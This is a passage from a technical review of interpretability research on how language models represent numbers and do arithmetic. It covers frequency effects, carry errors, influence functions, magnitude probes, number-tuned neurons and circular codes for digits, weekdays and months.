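If a model stored whole sums in a table, the frequency of the combination would matter more than the frequency of one number, and it did, but only slightly. Ranking pairs of numbers by how often they occur within five words of each other widened the gap to 79.3 points for multiplication and 21.7 for addition. Ranking by how often the first number occurs near the correct answer gave gaps of 89.9 and 21.9 points, though common answers are also easier to guess.

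Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply by. Given eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, with 99.6% accuracy and no gap. Its accuracy at converting years to months, also with eight examples, was 45.4%, with a gap of 55 points. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and warn that they may not have eliminated every confounder.

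### Frequency in newer models

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the causal claim, but on comparisons rather than sums. A typical question is whether France or Brazil is larger. The training corpus of OLMo-2, an openly published family of models, mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that picks the more frequently mentioned name gets this wrong.

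The team trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a small share of example comparisons of countries' areas. At each stage of training, they fitted a regression to test whether the models' choices followed the frequency of the names, their order in the question or the true areas. When the examples made up 0.1% of the data, the models first picked the more frequent name, then went by position, and finally picked the larger country. When the team selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and correct choices came earlier. Even late in training, models trained on the natural distribution were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

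OLMo-2 models, which were trained only on natural text, went through the phases in much the same order. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. On country areas, the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models eventually learned to choose correctly, while the two smaller models kept choosing by position.

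Picking the more familiar name is a general rule, though applied to the wrong quantity, so this frequency effect does not look like it comes from a table of stored comparisons.

Models may use such a shortcut even when they can produce the relevant numbers. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, had ten models compare rivers, cities and other items, and separately give their lengths, populations and other values. The models' numbers implied the right ranking more often than their direct comparisons did. For the smallest models, a regression on popularity, word associations and order of mention predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers more when those numbers were accurate.

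Training for step-by-step reasoning reduces the effect of frequency but may not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, still did better on more probable examples and tasks and used fewer "thinking tokens" on them. None of these later studies repeats the 2022 test on sums, so they do not show how much a number's frequency still affects addition in current models.

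### Errors that follow size and carries

Other errors are the kind expected from a rule. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model comparing pairs of three-digit numbers was 97% accurate when one number was half the other, but only 68% accurate when they differed by a fifteenth. People show a similar effect when they compare digits. A noisy code for magnitude would produce this pattern.

A model can't store a separate answer for every sum of two 20-digit numbers, because there are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs, so it can't get a random sum of that length right by looking it up. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models from 2024 and 2025 random sums of up to 100 digits and sorted the mistakes. Most of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of two kinds. In one, the model lined up the two numbers wrongly, as if one had been shifted by a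 few places. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when the column added up to 10. Together, these accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

For several models, these carrying errors seemed to occur independently of one another. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, its chance of correctly answering a sum with n borderline carries is (1 − p)ⁿ. A sum with 15 borderline carries typically has about 75 digits, and at p = 2% the model would get it right 74% of the time. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, presumably because its tokenizer groups digits in threes.

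Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain the borderline cases by proposing that the model estimates the carry into a column as a continuous value, with some noise, and then rounds it down. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Together they are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 in the hundreds column, so the correct carry is 1. When Qwen3-4B added three 10-digit numbers at a time, its errors were concentrated where the continuous value was close to a whole number.

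In *Close enough?* (2026), small Qwen3.5 models did better on multiplication without carries, but their mistakes did not follow the off-by-one pattern seen in addition. Models generate all these long answers over many steps, so the errors reflect the whole process and not the feedforward layers alone.

### Tracing answers to training documents

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one document were missing from its training data. Retraining the model without each document would be far too expensive, so the method uses gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the prediction error fastest. For a document z and an answer z′, a common form is

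influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the prediction error, and H describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. The score is high when weight changes that help the model predict the document also help it produce the answer.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare factual questions with mathematical ones. Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope between two points, and wrote out their working. The study then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. The influence scores cover only the feedforward weights and treat attention as fixed.

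For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the team found documents in the sample that contained steps of the solution but ranked below the top 500.

A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers, while most factual questions depended on separate documents. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The team concludes that the models apply procedures learned from similar worked problems instead of retrieving answers.

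This is good evidence about how the models organise a calculation, but weaker evidence about how they carry out single steps. So many documents contain 7 − 4 = 3 that removing one would barely affect a stored answer. Therefore, even if the model looked the result up, none of them would need to rank high. Ruis and colleagues also say that their sample, a small part of the training data, may have missed rare documents on which the answers depend, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

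Influence functions are less reliable for facts than their use suggests. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that support particular facts. They checked whether influence functions could find those sentences for facts that a model learned only when the sentences were included. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Many of the others mentioned only one. The absence of arithmetic answers from the top ranks is therefore weaker evidence against lookup than it seems. The contrast between arithmetic and factual questions is stronger evidence, because both results come from the same models and method.

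### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

To decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a model could convert both lengths to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether models do this, using seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The correct answer depends on the sign of

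margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04. The second length is greater, but only just.

Accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and dropped sharply near zero. A noisy comparison of converted lengths would produce this pattern. A vote between two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, would also produce it, because the cues conflict when lengths in different units are nearly equal.

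The team built surrogate models to decide between such explanations. These are simple regressions that predict how strongly the language model prefers one answer. The candidate inputs included converted quantities, the separate numbers and units, and surface cues such as first digits and familiar pairs of units. The table shows the share of variation in preference that four of the surrogates explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths (1 would be a perfect prediction). "Close" comparisons have a margin within 0.2 of zero.

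| Inputs to the surrogate | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between numbers and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The exact margin hardly varies in close comparisons, so it could explain little of the variation in the model's preferences there. But the crude cues explain about three-quarters of that variation, and they would not explain it well if the model were making an exact comparison with random noise.

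The team then used a form of activation patching that learns which directions to replace. They took the difference between the numbers from one prompt and the difference between the units from another, and inserted both into a third. The answer followed these differences more reliably than it followed replacements based on converted lengths or on the four separate components. But the two differences add up to the exact margin, so a model that combined them precisely would also pass this test, and the evidence that the combination is crude comes from the surrogates.

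Sasaki and colleagues caution that their linear models may miss more complex strategies, and that they have neither identified a unique mechanism nor completely ruled out the alternatives. If they are right about the cues, the model does not fully fit either account. It does not need a stored answer to compare 110 cm and 1.2 m, because the cues apply to any pair of numbers and units, but it does not carry out the exact rule.

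### Why behaviour fits several mechanisms

A rule can also fail on rare numbers. If a number seldom appears in the training text, its vector may be imprecise, and every sum that includes it will be less accurate even if the model's rule for addition is correct. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that some arithmetic errors depend on how closely a number's vector fits the model's circular pattern, and that moving imprecise vectors closer to the pattern improved accuracy. A gap like GPT-J's could therefore arise even if the model stores no table of sums.

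Frequency can also influence what a model writes when it is unsure. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) tested models on problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. Mistral-7B wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time on many tasks, instead of 10%, and the first wrong digit in its incorrect answers was skewed even more towards small values. Small digits are also the most common in the training text the paper examined. It traces the bias mainly to feedforward neurons in late layers.

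More generally, a model can improve at a task through relevant training text without copying that text. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that translation improved as related phrases became more common in the training data, but the gains did not come from imitating how often those phrases occurred.

A model that uses a lookup table does not necessarily fail on rare sums. The 100-entry table for last digits has no rare entries, because every pair of last digits occurs in many sums. A model that used this table would fail mainly when its rough estimate of the sum was off, so its errors would depend on the size and structure of the sum, as they would if the model followed a rule.

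## Evidence from probes for magnitude and order

If a model applies a rule to the magnitudes of numbers, its activations for 1, 2, 3 and so on should lie in order along a direction or path, something like a number line. But a lookup table can also take its inputs from such a line, so finding one is only weak evidence that the model applies a rule.

Most probes for magnitude read the residual stream, so attention or feedforward layers could have produced any number line they find.

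### Training and scoring a magnitude probe

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length of number from 2 to 10 digits. They recorded the residual stream after every layer. For each layer they fitted a ridge regression on 80% of the questions, choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise

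Σ(log₂ x − h·w − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here x is the number and h is the residual-stream vector at its last digit. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training examples. This overfitting is a serious risk because each vector has thousands of coordinates. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a probe with 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers. The fit was perfect at every layer, so it did not help identify the layer that encodes magnitude best. Researchers therefore need to score a probe on examples not used in training.

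The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the mean. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe that always guesses the mean. Zhu and colleagues found high scores at every layer, including the first.

When numbers cover such a wide range, even a crude probe can achieve a high R². In a dataset like this one, a probe that detected only the number of digits would predict log₂ x with an R² of about 0.99. The probe on the first block of LLaMA-2-7B came close to detecting only length, since its predictions for numbers of equal length fell into horizontal bands. By layer 10, the predictions followed the actual values closely. As a control, the team trained probes to predict a random number that had the same length as the two in the question but did not appear in it. These probes did consistently worse, so the activations must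 contain information beyond length.

Linear probes did not recover the exact values of numbers. At every layer, the probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time, and even an R² of 0.999 on this dataset would leave a typical error of about 20%. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units did not clearly do better, which the team takes as evidence that the numbers are encoded linearly or almost linearly.

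"Linear" here means only that a weighted sum of the activations gives log₂ x, which the team chose as its target for numerical stability. The result therefore doesn't show that the model spaces numbers evenly.

### Even or logarithmic spacing

The numbers 10 and 20 are as far apart as 990 and 1,000 on an evenly spaced number line, but as far apart as 500 and 1,000 on a logarithmic one, where distance depends only on the ratio between numbers.

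To measure the spacing, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave models prompts containing several numbers, each followed by an equals sign and a copy of the number. They recorded the residual stream at the final equals sign, just before the model copied the last number. Most of the numbers were close to powers of ten. They then reduced the activations to a single line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction that varies most closely with the numbers.

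The table shows how well each line preserved the order of the numbers (1 is perfect) and the factor by which the gaps grew from one power of ten to the next. A factor of 10 means even spacing, 1 means logarithmic spacing, and below 1 means even more compression. The team reported the best-fitting layer for each method, so the two halves of a row may come from different layers.

| Model | PCA: order | PCA: gap growth | PLS: order | PLS: gap growth |
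|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |

With PCA, five of the six models have an ordered line with spacing that is roughly logarithmic or even more compressed. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, whose PCA line hardly preserves order, so its spacing means little. With PLS, the spacing looks less compressed in every model.

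Some of the order may come from the length of the numbers. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random letter strings of matching token lengths, PCA still ordered the strings by length, with a score of 0.89 in both Pythia and Mistral. The score was only 0.11 in GPT-2 Large, so length can't explain the number line in that model.

Cacioli separated length from magnitude more directly, using distances between activations instead of a single line. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity" and measured the distance between the residual-stream vectors for every pair. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference between the logarithms of two numbers explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while the plain difference explained 14% to 32%. With both magnitude and digit count in the analysis, log-magnitude explained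 55% to 63% of the variation and digit count 8% to 15%. Nearly all of these numbers are single tokens in Llama 3, so the number of tokens can't explain the result either.

Cacioli also saw no sign of a periodic code beyond what the logarithm explained. But 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards are multiples of ten (the exception is the number 15), and a circle of period 10 would put every multiple of ten at the same point. With these numbers, Cacioli could hardly have detected the circles that other researchers find.

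### How one code can pass both tests

Both studies cite Zhu and colleagues as evidence that numbers are evenly spaced. But Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted the logarithm of each number, so their success supports a logarithmic number line at least as much.

Results can also differ because studies test different numbers. If a model placed every number n exactly at log n, a straight line fitted to those positions would still explain much of their variation, but how much would depend on which numbers the researcher tested.

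| Numbers tested | R² of a straight line fitted to an exactly logarithmic code |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 0.99 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.93 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.80 |
| Cacioli's 26 numbers | 0.58 |

A researcher who tried only a straight line on a narrow range of numbers would probably accept the fit. Real activations show the same ambiguity. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), which examines the language models inside systems that also process images, projected activations for the numbers from 1 to 100 onto their main direction of variation. In the group with the better-ordered number lines, a logarithm fitted the projections with an average R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a straight line.

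The activations might also encode number in more than one way. If they hold log n along one direction and n, much more faintly, along another, PCA will find the first because the activations vary more along it. A regression trained to predict n can rely on the second. This could be why PLS produced less compressed lines than PCA. In that case both spacings would be real, and it would be more useful to ask which direction a later layer uses.

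A compressed code makes sense if small numbers are more common in text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, work out the best position φ(n) for each number on a line of fixed length when later layers read the line with constant noise. If training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to their frequency p(n), each number should get space in proportion to that frequency:

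φ(n) = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n)

If p(n) falls as 1/n, this sum grows roughly as log n. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web pages and found that their frequency fell more slowly, as n to the power −0.77. By the same formula, positions should grow roughly as n to the power 0.23, which is less compressed than a logarithm. The power that best fitted the distances in the models was about 0.01, which is practically logarithmic. Frequency may explain why the code is compressed, but this derivation underestimates how strongly.

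### Neurons tuned to numbers

Wu and colleagues recorded feedforward neurons directly in 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentences "The number is 1", "The number is 2" and so on up to 40. In each model, they picked the neuron whose activation correlated best with some of the numbers and tested it on the rest. The correlation on the held-out numbers ranged from 0.68 to 0.98, so every model had at least one neuron with strong magnitude tuning.

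The shape of the tuning depended on how the team selected neurons. When the team chose those with the highest correlation with the number, it found only monotonic neurons, whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number grows. This result was almost inevitable, because a neuron that responds most at 20 and 21 and equally weakly at 1 and 40 has a correlation of zero with the number, however reliably it responds.

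The team then selected neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can rise and then fall, fitted their activations. They counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the curve fitted clearly better than a straight line and peaked between 5 and 36. Every model had bell-shaped neurons. They made up 43% of the 30 best-fitting neurons in Llama-3.1-70B and 40% in Mistral-Small-24B, but 0% in most of the Qwen models. The exact shares depend on the thresholds. Because a quadratic curve bends only once, it would fit poorly to a neuron that fires for numbers ending in 8, like the one that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B.

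Many of the neurons with bell-shaped response curves respond to number words as well as digit tokens. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, these neurons' responses to numerals and number words had an average correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for randomly chosen neurons. The correlations were mostly weaker in the Qwen models.

The shape of a neuron's response does not establish whether the neuron acts as a stored key ("numbers near 18") or measures a quantity. Small networks trained on modular addition apply a rule using neurons that each prefer certain values, as bell-shaped neurons do, and monotonic neurons can make up a table. Wu and colleagues observed the number neurons but did not test whether the models rely on them.

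### Counting characters in a line

Models also track quantities that never appear as numerals. Emails and source code often have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts such text has to detect when the next word won't fit. Tokens aren't labeled with their length, so the model has to learn how many characters each one has and add them up.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last line has reached 42 characters when the next word should be "aluminum." The word needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model correctly predicts a line break. When the next word should be "tin" instead, it fits and the model writes it.

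A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, not the straight number line that such a high R² would normally suggest, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. The curve is still one-dimensional in the sense that the count alone determines the position on it. The probe succeeds because some weighted sum of the coordinates grows steadily with the count, even though the curve bends.

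Ten learned features together cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count increases. The same code can be described as ten overlapping detectors or as one continuous quantity.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve is useful. First, a curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight line, 150 positions would either be so close together that noise blurs them or span a very large range of activation strengths. Second, the model can rotate a curve, whereas a linear operation on a single straight line could only stretch or shift the positions. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend strongly to the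 previous line break when the end of the line is near.

Two experiments also tested whether the model uses this code. Removing the six dimensions mainly hurt predictions where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum."

This is good evidence that a model encodes and uses a quantity, but it provides little information about feedforward layers. Attention contributed four times as much to the character count as the feedforward layers, so the team left them out of its account of how the count arises.

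### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar paths in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Their four tasks covered how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the magnitude of numbers in web text. They measured magnitude in powers of ten, so 1 to 9 counted as level 0 and 10 to 99 as level 1. They trained probes on the residual stream and then applied PCA to the average activation for each value.

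| Quantity | Best probe score on held-out data | Components that hold 90% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 52.5–57.3% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 98.3–99.6% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 94.3–94.7% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 74.6–82.1% correct | 1–4 |
| Magnitude | R² 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Magnitude was readable in all three models, but the averages formed no clear ordered path. In the two Gemma models, none of the 20 learned features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily with it. The probes also overfitted, with an R² above 0.93 on their training data.

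The single component found for brackets is weaker evidence of order than it seems. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and depth 0 differed from them. A component that separates positions outside all brackets from those inside at least one can account for most of the variation without putting the other depths in order.

Other studies found number lines, which seems to conflict with the missing path for magnitude, but those studies used short artificial prompts. Probes predict magnitude less accurately in natural text. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes for log-magnitude on Mistral-7B and got an R² above 0.998 on artificial questions but only 0.51 on scientific papers. They suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces.

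*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) provides some support for this. Hu, Niu and Varma compared the residual-stream vectors for 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic and sequences. Within most tasks the vectors kept much the same arrangement, with those for close numbers more alike than those for distant ones. But in Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. A model could therefore have an ordered number line in each context, while an average over many contexts shows none. Bassi and Tomar did not separate the numbers by role, so their data can't confirm that this happened.

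### Readable information that the model may not use

Even an intervention can fail to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Bassi and Tomar swapped the three main directions between tokens with different values, and the probes' accuracy dropped at least 28 times as much as when they swapped random directions. They measured the effect on the probes and not on the models' predictions, so, as they point out, the result shows where the information is concentrated but not whether the models' behaviour depends on it.

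Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the activations they probed affected the model's answers. Their probes could read a number from the activations at any later token in the question, but patching most of those tokens in Mistral-7B hardly changed the answer. Patching the digits themselves affected the answer in the early layers, and patching the last token affected it in the late ones.

Even at the digits, the quantity a probe could read was not the one that affected the answer. At the 7 in 5678, a probe can read the value so far, 567. Replacing the activations at that digit with those from 9999, where the value so far is 999, made the model answer 6,932 to 5678 + 1234. This is the sum of 5,698 and 1,234, so the replacement had changed only the tens digit of the first number.

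Cacioli tested whether shifting activations along the magnitude direction changed how Llama-3-8B-Instruct compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random direction. The magnitude direction came from the probe that fitted 26 numbers perfectly, but many other directions would have fitted them too, so the later layers may use magnitude in a way that this test missed.

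The gap between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of models' answers is widest when the two numbers are in different notations. Yuchi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Linear classifiers trained on the models' activations picked the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and two of the models almost always named the second number.

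The classifiers don't prove that the models had worked out the answer, because a linear classifier can itself subtract one number's logarithm from the other's if the activations contain both. In four of the models, however, the classifier was much better at close comparisons than the separately probed magnitudes would allow. This suggests that these models had compared the numbers internally but failed to use the result in their answer.

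Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two two-digit numbers, down to the feedforward neurons that compare them. The model's number representations are curved, but patching along a single straight direction in layer 13 was enough to change many of its answers. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's magnitude to the second number's position, where the two magnitudes lie along separate, nearly perpendicular directions.

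Feedforward neurons then compare the two numbers in two steps. Six neurons in layer 14 respond only to certain pairs of numbers, such as those where one number lies in a certain range or the two are close together. Some of these neurons compare the numbers, but only within such a set of pairs. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results, and some of these six neurons respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever the first is. When the team held all twelve neurons at their original values, patching the two magnitudes had much less effect on the answer.

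The mechanism needs more parts than a single neuron that computes the difference between the numbers, but far fewer than a table of pairs. The neurons in layer 15 turn the responses of those in layer 14 into a comparison that works across the whole range tested, but someone who examined only layer 14 might take its neurons for stored responses to particular ranges. Hindupur and colleagues caution that their patches show only what is sufficient to change the answer. The model may have other ways to reach it, and they tested only pairs with different first digits.

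## Evidence from probes for digits and periodic features

Linear probes recover the rough size of a number but seldom its exact value. A model needs exact values, or at least exact digits, to answer 27 + 48, so researchers have also looked for codes that preserve digits or residues. A feedforward layer could use such a code as input to a small lookup table of digit pairs or to a rule that adds angles.

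### Errors in single digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was wrong on 6% of the pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. A noisy number line would instead make 121 and 122 much easier to confuse than 121 and 221. The error rates also don't fit the distance effect in *Learning to Learn a Language*, where accuracy fell as the numbers got closer, so the pattern may depend on the model or the prompt.

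The model also added seven numbers at a time, with totals up to 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, and often not the last one. Levy and Geva saw a similar pattern when GPT-4o added 15 numbers.

If a model added using only positions on a number line, noise should make it give nearby answers, such as 831 or 834 when the sum is 833. Errors of exactly 10 are good evidence against this method, but they don't show that the model misread a digit, because a wrong carry can cause the same error.

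### Reading digits from circles

To find the digits in the activations, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number up to 2,000 on its own and recorded the residual stream at its last token. They then trained a separate circular probe for each digit position. The probe is a matrix P with two rows, chosen to minimise

Σ ‖Ph − (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))‖²

Here h is the residual-stream vector, t is the digit and b is the base. The probe reduces thousands of coordinates to a point in a plane, whose angle gives the digit. For the tens digit of 375, the target angle is 252°. If the point is at 245°, dividing by 36° gives 6.8, which rounds to 7.

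Any number can be written in other bases, which provides a comparison. The table shows how often the probes got every digit of a number right on 200 numbers held out from training, averaged over layers from the third onwards.

| Base | Digits needed | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
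| 2000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the best single layer, base 10 reached 0.96 in Llama and 1.00 in Mistral. The comparison with base 2 is unfair because base 2 requires eleven correct digits, but base 7 requires only four, the same as base 10, and still fails. The result is more surprising for Llama, which has a single token for each number below 1,000, than for Mistral, whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits.

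Base 5 probably does well because 5 divides 10. The last base-5 digit of a number is its remainder after division by 5, which the last decimal digit determines. The next two base-5 digits depend on the remainders after division by 25 and 125, which the last two and last three decimal digits determine. The two leading digits change only every 125 and every 625 numbers, so a rough estimate of the number's size is usually enough to determine them. Base 2 also shares a factor with 10, but several of its digits repeat with periods such as 16, 32 and 64, which match neither the decimal digits nor rough size.

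Success in base 10 supports circles with periods 10, 100 and 1,000 as much as it supports a code for individual digits. On a smooth circle of period 100, the numbers 30 to 39 lie between 108° and 140.4°. A probe that turns this circle back by 16.2° puts all ten within 18° of 108°, the target for a tens digit of 3, so they all round to the correct digit. With little enough noise, the probe can therefore read the tens digit even though 37 and 38 have different positions on the circle.

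Two further tests suggest that the probes found more than a quirk of the numerals. Without extra training, the Llama probes also decoded the number words from "zero" to "fifty", with up to 68.6% accuracy. Levy and Geva also reversed the two directions for one digit at layer 3, which turns the point by 180° and should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, so that 375 becomes 325. On prompts such as "375+0=", the model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. Replacing the token with a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time. However, the reversed directions had to be 19 times their normal strength, which pushed the activations far outside the model's usual range.

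### Sinusoidal probes

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* examines the token vectors before any layer has processed them. A model has only one such vector for a number like 437, so a probe has to be tested on numbers that were missing from its training data.

The sinusoidal probe can predict integers that were missing from its training data because a formula assigns each integer from 0 to 999 a fixed list of sine and cosine values. The probe learns one projection for the token vectors and another for the lists, then picks the integer whose projected list best matches the projected vector. The formula supplies a list for 437, for example, even if the probe never trained on that number.

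This probe recovered unseen numbers almost perfectly in nearly all tested models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and it consistently beat linear, logarithmic and binary probes. Its accuracy fell to zero when the team shuffled the vectors among the numbers, so the probe could not simply fit arbitrary vectors.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its token vectors show little of the sinusoidal pattern and the probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B. A model can evidently add well without clean sinusoidal token vectors, although its later layers might still build a sinusoidal code.

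Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to the residual stream and to numbers in natural text, including medical and cooking texts. They used a stricter probe that gives each feature a single sine wave and learns its frequency, height and starting point. In most layers of six models, these probes were more than 90% accurate, and accuracy was lowest mainly in the first and last layers. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to natural text, while those trained on natural text worked on both.

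### Circles for weekdays and months

A circle is an obvious way to code weekdays and months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for such circles, without deciding in advance where they should be, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They trained sparse autoencoders or used existing ones for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped learned features that pointed in similar directions, and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In both models, the plot for one group showed the weekdays in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the months in the same way.

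The models differed much more in what they could do. The team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of a starting day or month and an interval.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as random guessing, which would get 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right. So the presence of a circle doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

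In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved the point for the stated day or month to another position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Later layers therefore use the circle's information about the starting day or month, but they don't necessarily add angles on it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers these day and month questions with base-10 addition.

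The circle might also represent times between two days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

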